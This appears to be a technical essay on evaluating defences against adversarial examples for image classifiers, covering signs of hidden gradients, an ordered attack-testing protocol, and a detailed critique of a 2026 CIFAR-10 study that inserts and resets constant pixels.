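Even a perfect projection can let adversarial examples through. Defense-GAN replaces each MNIST digit with a similar image that a generative network can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the images the generator can produce, and a perfect projection would return these unchanged. The real defence finds the closest image only approximately, so it alters them, and BPDA succeeded on only 45% of images. Any protection Defense-GAN offers therefore comes from errors in its projection.

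If a defence chooses the removed subspace separately for each image, the attacker can also influence which directions it removes. The MNIST experiment that removed seven directions avoided this problem by computing them from the clean image, but a deployed defence would have only the attacked image.

### Signs of hidden gradients

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 machine learning conference and found that seven relied on hidden gradients, meaning gradients that are zero, random or misleading. They broke six of these completely and one partially. They list five warning signs:

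- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones.
- An attack with an unlimited budget doesn't succeed on every image.
- Random sampling, for example of 100,000 points within the budget, finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
- A much larger budget doesn't increase the attack's success.

A fixed linear projection doesn't hide gradients by itself, because automatic differentiation can compute its gradient exactly. If one of these signs appears, the cause may be a rounding step after the projection, code that automatic differentiation can't follow, or a saturated softmax.

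These failures still occur in recent work on image classifiers. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a ResNet-20 kept 16% robust accuracy under an iterative attack that could change every pixel across its full range, although the true figure should be zero. The paper attributes this to hidden gradients under the cross-entropy loss.

*Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classification. One of them, Hyperprior, did well against attacks that used gradients computed through the defence, but its accuracy collapsed under black-box attacks and some versions of BPDA. The models that reconstruct more realistic images lost only a little accuracy under adaptive attacks. Preprocessing can therefore provide some robustness to adaptive attacks, but withstanding PGD through the defence isn't enough to show it.

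### An order for the tests

A network with a projection step needs several tests, each of which helps to interpret the next. As in the removal experiments, only images that f(Px) classifies correctly before the attack should count. The attack budget should limit the change to x, before the projection.

1. Transfer an attack from the original network at the usual budget. If it causes many errors, the removal has already failed. If it causes few, we know only that these particular perturbations depended on the removed directions.
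2. Transfer the attack at larger budgets. If errors become more common, as in the resizing experiment, the surviving part of the perturbation still leads towards a boundary. If they don't, other perturbations may still work. The original network should face the same larger budgets, since its accuracy will usually fall too.
3. Run PGD on f(Px) at the usual budget, with several random restarts. If accuracy falls to the original network's level under attack, the removal provides no measurable protection. If it stays higher, the difference is a first estimate of the protection. If PGD causes no more errors than the transferred attack, it is probably not working properly.
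4. Run AutoAttack on f(Px). A large further drop in accuracy means that PGD was too weak, perhaps because of its fixed step size or the cross-entropy loss. A similar result makes the estimate from PGD more credible.
5. Run an attack without gradients on f(Px), such as Square Attack, and try random points within the budget. If these cause errors on images that survived the gradient-based attacks, the gradients were hidden or the attacks poorly tuned. If they find nothing new, the robustness may be real, but this doesn't prove it.

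The final robust accuracy should include only images that survive every attack.

Mixup Inference shows why the comparison in the third step is useful. This defence averages a network's outputs over mixtures of the input with other images. Its developers reported 63.4% accuracy under an attack that ignored the defence, and about 57% under their adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues considered this gap suspiciously small. When they computed gradients through the mixing step, accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the same network scored without the defence.

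They advise researchers to attack the whole defence with as simple a method as possible, and to use a loss that rises only when the attack gets closer to succeeding. They treat attacks that ignore the defence as a sanity check and would put those results in an appendix. They also warn against relying on automated tools. AutoAttack only partly succeeded against two defences that they broke completely. Croce and Hein, who created AutoAttack, describe it as a minimum test for new defences.

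Attacking the network without its projection is also worthwhile, especially if it was trained on projected images. ME-Net, for example, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. A BPDA attack reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 35%, and averaging the gradient over 40 random deletions at each step reduced it to 15%. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked the network alone and couldn't get its accuracy below 10%. Most of the remaining robustness therefore seems to come from the training rather than from preprocessing the attacked image.

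The attack software needs checking too. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) scored each attack by how close it came, across a range of budgets, to the best result from any attack tested. On CIFAR-10, one library's version of APGD scored 90.9% and another's scored 26%. The researchers attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Someone using the weaker version could wrongly conclude that a network is robust.

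### When removal costs nothing

Removal is most useful as a defence when the network is sensitive to coordinates that carry no information about the class. For example, a system might add a border of constant grey pixels to every photograph. These pixels never vary during training, so training doesn't stop the network from becoming very sensitive to them. If an attacker changes the border, the system can reset it to grey before classification. The reset doesn't change clean images, so it doesn't reduce accuracy on them.

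Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, inserted constant pixels into CIFAR-10 images. Resetting these pixels left clean accuracy at 95.63%. Their attacker didn't differentiate through the reset.

After the reset, the deployed classifier's output doesn't depend on what the border contained before. No adaptive attack can therefore exploit the border unless the attacker can change it after the reset.

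The photograph's own pixels can still be attacked. An adaptive attacker computes the gradient with the border already reset to grey, ignores the border's entries and uses the full ℓ∞ budget on every other pixel. A transferred attack can fail to reveal this vulnerability because it also changes the border. This doesn't reduce the budget for the other pixels, but the attack then computes its next gradient on an image with the altered border, so the signs it chooses for the photograph may be wrong once the border is grey again.

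How much protection the reset adds also depends on where the attacker has access. If the attacker can submit only the photograph and the system adds the border afterwards, the attacker can't alter the border and the reset changes nothing. If the attacker can alter the data between the reset and the network, the reset gives no protection.

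## A worked case: images expanded with constant pixels

In a February 2026 study, Bai and colleagues tested which pixels an attack depends on. They inserted constant pixels between the pixels of CIFAR-10 images, trained a network on the enlarged images, attacked it, and then reset the inserted pixels to their constant values. They conclude that the loss is steep along the inserted pixels and comparatively flat along the original ones.

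### Enlarging, attacking and resetting

The enlargement comes from *Symmetry Breaking in Neural Network Optimization* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), which found that it makes image classifiers more accurate. With an expansion factor F, each original pixel is placed in an F × F block whose other pixels all have a fixed value. At F = 5, a CIFAR-10 image grows from 32 to 160 pixels a side, and 96% of its 76,800 colour values are constants.

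Bai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 whose first layer slides a 7 × 7 filter across the image two pixels at a time (a stride of 2). The attacker could change every value of the enlarged image, inserted or original, by up to 8/255. After the attack, they reset the inserted pixels and classified the result. The table shows accuracy at F = 5 with inserted pixels of value 0:

| Attack | Ordinary network | Expanded network | Expanded network after reset |
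|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.47% | 95.63% | 95.63% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.07% | 0.00% | 88.11% |
| BIM, 10 steps | 0.11% | 0.00% | 60.02% |
| APGD, 20 steps | 0.10% | 0.00% | 88.10% |
| Targeted APGD | 0.02% | 0.00% | 86.86% |
| AutoAttack | 0.01% | 0.00% | 86.25% |

The paper gives two different averages for the last column, 81.87% and 85.88%. The first is the mean over the five attacks listed. The text mentions seven attacks, so the second may include two that are missing from the tables. Accuracy under those two would have to average 95.9%, about the same as clean accuracy. The same calculation for the other networks in that table gives 95.3% to 95.7%, also close to their clean accuracy, so this explanation is plausible.

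### Steep walls along the inserted pixels

As with the grey border, training doesn't penalise a steep loss along the inserted pixels. Bai and colleagues argue that the expanded network becomes more accurate by forming a deeper but narrower basin around each image, with steep walls along the inserted pixels. An iterative attack moves the image up these walls, and the reset brings it back down. They offer this as a geometric explanation of why accurate networks tend to be fragile. They present the reset as a diagnosis, not a defence, because their attacker doesn't differentiate through it.

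The fill value makes little difference. The tests covered four constants from 0 to 0.5 and two patterns that cycle through a negative value, zero and a positive value, all at F = 5. Clean accuracy stayed between 95.34% and 95.65%, and accuracy under PGD after the reset stayed between 85.73% and 88.11%.

Ordinary photographs also vary very little in many directions. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, calculated that 216 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions hold 95% of its variance. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, split adversarial perturbations into a part that runs along the set of natural images and a part that leaves it. The first part produced only a tiny share of the change in the network's output. The inserted pixels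 may therefore exaggerate an effect that also occurs with ordinary images.

Bai and colleagues describe the walls both as steep gradients and as sharp curvature, but they report no gradient sizes or second derivatives. Their most direct evidence is a plot of the loss during a PGD attack against the values of one original pixel and an inserted neighbour. The loss climbs during the attack and drops after the reset. But the attack changes all 76,800 values together, so the plot can't show which of them raised the loss. The experiment is evidence about slope at most, and even that needs closer examination. The analysis below is not in the paper, though most of it uses the paper's figures.

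### Many pixels or steep pixels?

The claim that expansion reduces robustness depends on a drop in accuracy from 0.07% to 0.00% under PGD. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the difference is seven images. Both networks fail almost completely at this budget, and only smaller budgets could show which one is more fragile.

The attacker also has 25 times as many values to change in the expanded image. If each value can change by at most 8/255, the largest perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 8.7, compared with 1.74 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 image.

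An ℓ∞ attack typically moves most values close to the limit, so at F = 5 the inserted pixels contain about 96% of the perturbation's squared length, whatever the shape of the loss. If every pixel had the same slope, the inserted pixels would also produce about 96% of the first-order rise in the loss, and the reset would remove that share. The reset could therefore have a large effect even if no inserted pixel were steeper than an original one. Establishing that there are steep walls would require showing that the slope per pixel is larger for inserted pixels than for original ones.

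Earlier work suggests that more pixels alone can make a network more vulnerable. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to up to 256 pixels a side by copying adjacent pixels, and trained a network at each size. The sum of the absolute gradient entries grew with the square root of the number of input values, and the networks became more vulnerable, although strong adversarial training removed the effect. At F = 5, the same rule would multiply the sum by five. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports a similar trend in real images of different resolutions. On one dataset, an untargeted attack needed a mean squared change about 15 times smaller at 400 pixels a side than at 64.

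*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) argues that more dimensions don't necessarily make a classifier more vulnerable. In its experiment, enlarging images by interpolating between pixels and adding a little noise made a linear classifier no more vulnerable. With more pixels, a perturbation can change the score more, but the image's own contribution to the score grows at the same rate.

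Constant pixels don't have this compensating effect, because they contain no information about the class. Suppose all the weights of a linear classifier have the same size and the inserted pixels are zero. Expanding the image with F = 5 then multiplies the largest possible change in the score by 25, while the clean image's score stays the same. The inserted pixels could therefore be a serious weakness even if the loss isn't steep along any one of them.

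### What the accuracy after the reset measures

Bai and colleagues attribute the errors that remain after the reset to the small part of the attack's budget that reaches the original pixels. But an ℓ∞ attack can change every original pixel by the full 8/255, as in the border example. Those changes may fail after the reset only because the attack chose them for an image whose inserted pixels were also changed.

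A small example shows how. Let r be the change to an original pixel and a the change to an inserted one, each limited to 0.1. Suppose the loss rises by

4r + 10a − 100ra

and the network errs when the rise exceeds 0.3. Sign steps of 0.05 from the clean image first increase both values. Once a reaches 0.05, the slope along r becomes negative, so the attack turns round and ends at r = −0.1 and a = 0.1, where the loss has risen by 1.6. Resetting a to zero leaves a rise of −0.4, which is less than the loss at the clean image. The reset appears to make the network robust, yet an attacker who changes only the original pixel to r = 0.1 raises the loss by 0.4 and causes an error.

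The BIM result fits this explanation. BIM uses half as many steps as PGD, but its perturbations cause far more errors after the reset. BIM starts at the clean image, so it computes its first gradient while the inserted pixels still have their usual values. PGD usually starts from a random point, where those pixels have already changed. In the example above, a single step of 0.1 from the clean image would reach r = 0.1 and a = 0.1, and the error would remain after the reset.

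The BIM result also gives an upper bound on the network's robustness to changes in the original pixels. After the reset, an image differs from the clean one only in its original pixels, each within the budget, so every remaining error is a successful attack on those pixels alone. The true robust accuracy of the network with the reset is therefore at most 60.02%, and the 88.11% from PGD overestimates it by at least 28 percentage points.

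The ranking of the other attacks is also suspicious. AutoAttack includes a targeted version of APGD, so the network's accuracy should normally be no higher under AutoAttack than under targeted APGD alone. But at F = 3 and a stride of 2, accuracy after the reset is 83.37% under AutoAttack and 72.50% under targeted APGD. This can happen because neither attack was optimized against the network with the reset included.

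As with the resized ImageNet images, a precomputed attack can fail after a much smaller change. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) reports that enlarging images from 330 to 331 pixels a side defeated most perturbations from both one-step and iterative attacks.

### When the expansion factor matches the stride

Bai and colleagues also varied the expansion factor F from 2 to 9, with first-layer strides of 2, 3 and 4. The reset gives almost no protection against PGD when F equals the stride, or when F = 2 and the stride is 4. For example, with F = 2 and a stride of 2, clean accuracy is 95.13%, but accuracy under PGD after the reset is 0.01%.

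They explain this by where the filter lands. If F is a multiple of the stride, the filter always lands on the same positions in the pattern of original and inserted pixels. They suggest that the network then learns less clearly that the inserted pixels are constant, so attacks use more directions that involve the original pixels, and the reset removes less of the attacks' effect.

This result implies that with F = 2 and a stride of 2, changes to the original pixels alone cause errors on practically every image. This contradicts the paper's general conclusion that the expanded classifier is stable along the original pixels. The network with F = 5 could be different, but we can't establish that from the transferred attacks.

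The way a convolution reuses its weights suggests a more specific explanation. When F equals the stride, the filter moves by one original pixel at each step, so each weight always lies over the same position in the F × F block. A few weights always multiply original pixels, and the others multiply only constants.

If the constants are zero, a weight that multiplies only inserted pixels has no effect on the training loss, so its gradient is zero. Only weight decay changes it, shrinking it slightly at each training step. With the published settings, 200 passes over the data would shrink such a weight to less than a ten-thousandth of its initial value. The inserted pixels then have essentially no effect on the network's output, so the attack has to change the original pixels, and the reset has nothing to remove.

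At F = 5 and a stride of 2, every weight is applied at every position in the block. It multiplies an original pixel one time in 25, which is enough to train it, and a constant the rest of the time. Because the same weight is used for both, the network can respond to a change in an inserted pixel much as it would to a change in an original one. The slope along the inserted pixels would then be a side effect of reusing weights, and higher accuracy wouldn't depend on it.

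Melamed and colleagues prove a related result for two-layer networks without shared weights. Suppose the training data never vary in ℓ of the d input dimensions, and k of the network's m neurons are active at an image. Without weight decay, the weights in the unvarying dimensions keep their random initial values. With high probability, the part of the output's gradient in those dimensions then has a length of at least

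√(kℓ / 2md)

With 96% of the dimensions constant and half the neurons active, this is 0.49. Weight decay multiplies the corresponding upper bound by (1 − ηλ)ᵀ after T training steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. In such a network, long training with weight decay would flatten the loss along the inserted pixel directions instead of making it rise steeply.

The weight-sharing explanation makes a prediction that the published results can test. If F and the stride have a common factor, some weights meet only constants and fade away. The remaining weights respond to the image as if both numbers had been divided by that factor. For example, F = 4 with a stride of 2 should behave like F = 2 with a stride of 1. Networks with the same reduced values should therefore recover to a similar degree:

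| Reduced F and stride | Networks (F, stride) | PGD accuracy after reset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 4) | 0.01%, 0.00%, 0.01% |
| 1 and 2 | (2, 4) | 0.07% |
| 2 and 1 | (4, 2), (6, 3), (8, 4) | 12.67%, 13.57%, 21.48% |
| 3 and 1 | (6, 2), (9, 3) | 64.12%, 57.36% |
| 4 and 1 | (8, 2) | 7.13% |
| 3 and 2 | (3, 2), (6, 4) | 81.57%, 78.49% |

Networks in the same row differ by less than nine percentage points, while the rows range from 0% to 82%. When F and the stride have no common factor, accuracy after the reset is between 73.57% and 92.85%, except at F = 2 and a stride of 3, where it is 40.44%. The explanation doesn't account for that exception, or for the low figure at F = 8 and a stride of 2. It also assumes that the network receives zeros at the inserted positions. Inspecting the trained first-layer weights would test it directly.

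### Where the extra accuracy comes from

Expansion raises clean accuracy even when the attack doesn't depend on the inserted pixels, so higher accuracy doesn't require steep walls. Resetting the inserted pixels has no effect on the attack against the network with F = 2 and a stride of 2, yet that network gains 4.66 percentage points in accuracy, compared with 5.16 for the network with F = 5.

A simpler explanation is that the ordinary network discards detail too early. A stride of 2 halves the resolution of a 32-pixel image in the first layer, but after expansion the same stride covers fewer original pixels. Clean accuracy follows this distance closely, assuming that the ordinary network has the same first layer:

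| Original pixels the filter moves per step | Networks (F, stride) | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ordinary network, stride 2 | 90.47% |
| 2 | (2, 4) | 93.33% |
| 1.5 | (2, 3) | 93.70% |
| 1.33 | (3, 4) | 94.18% |
| 1 | (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 4) | 95.10–95.39% |
| Less than 1 | All others | 94.52–95.83% |

The ordinary network is also a weak baseline. The normally trained ResNet-18 in the curvature regularisation study reached 94.9% accuracy without inserted pixels. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues found that expansion helps most when the original network performs poorly, and that filling the new positions with random numbers also improves accuracy. If those numbers changed from image to image, there were no constant values for walls to form around.

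They attribute the accuracy gain to constant inputs breaking a symmetry. Swapping two hidden neurons, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves a network's output unchanged, so many different sets of weights are equivalent. A constant input adds a new weight to each neuron, which they argue removes this equivalence and makes training easier. But swapping the new weights along with the others still leaves the output unchanged, so this argument doesn't explain the gain, although the gain is real.

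### Experiments that would decide

Several further experiments could separate the number of inserted pixels from their steepness and curvature:

- Run PGD on the original pixels only, with the inserted pixels fixed at their constants. This gives a direct estimate of the robust accuracy of the network with the reset, which can't exceed 60.02% at F = 5. A result near zero would mean that the original pixels are about as vulnerable as those of an ordinary network. A result near 60% would support the claim that the loss is flatter along them.
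- Run PGD on the inserted pixels only, and then on a random selection of 3,072 inserted values, the same number as there are original ones. If the attack on this selection needs a smaller budget than the attack on the original pixels, the inserted pixels are more dangerous individually as well as in total.
- Measure the average absolute gradient per colour value in each group, using differences between logits instead of the loss. If the averages are similar, the number of pixels explains the reset's effect. If the average is several times higher for inserted pixels, there really are steep walls.
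- Measure the largest second derivative in each group by running power iteration, using finite differences, with all the entries of the other group set to zero. The comparison should again use equal numbers of values, because a larger group can have a larger top eigenvalue simply by including more directions.
- Train networks on images enlarged by copying pixels, or with new random values in each image. If these are just as accurate, constant pixels aren't responsible for the accuracy gain.

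Melamed and colleagues made a similar comparison on simpler data. They reduced MNIST images to a 32-dimensional subspace of the original 784 dimensions, so the data didn't vary in directions perpendicular to it, and trained a three-layer network on them. They then ran PGD from 200 points, with perturbations confined to the subspace, perpendicular to it, or unrestricted. Starting training with smaller first-layer weights made the perpendicular and unrestricted attacks need longer perturbations, but it hardly changed the length needed within the subspace.

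As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published these tests for images expanded with constant pixels, or a reply to Bai and colleagues.
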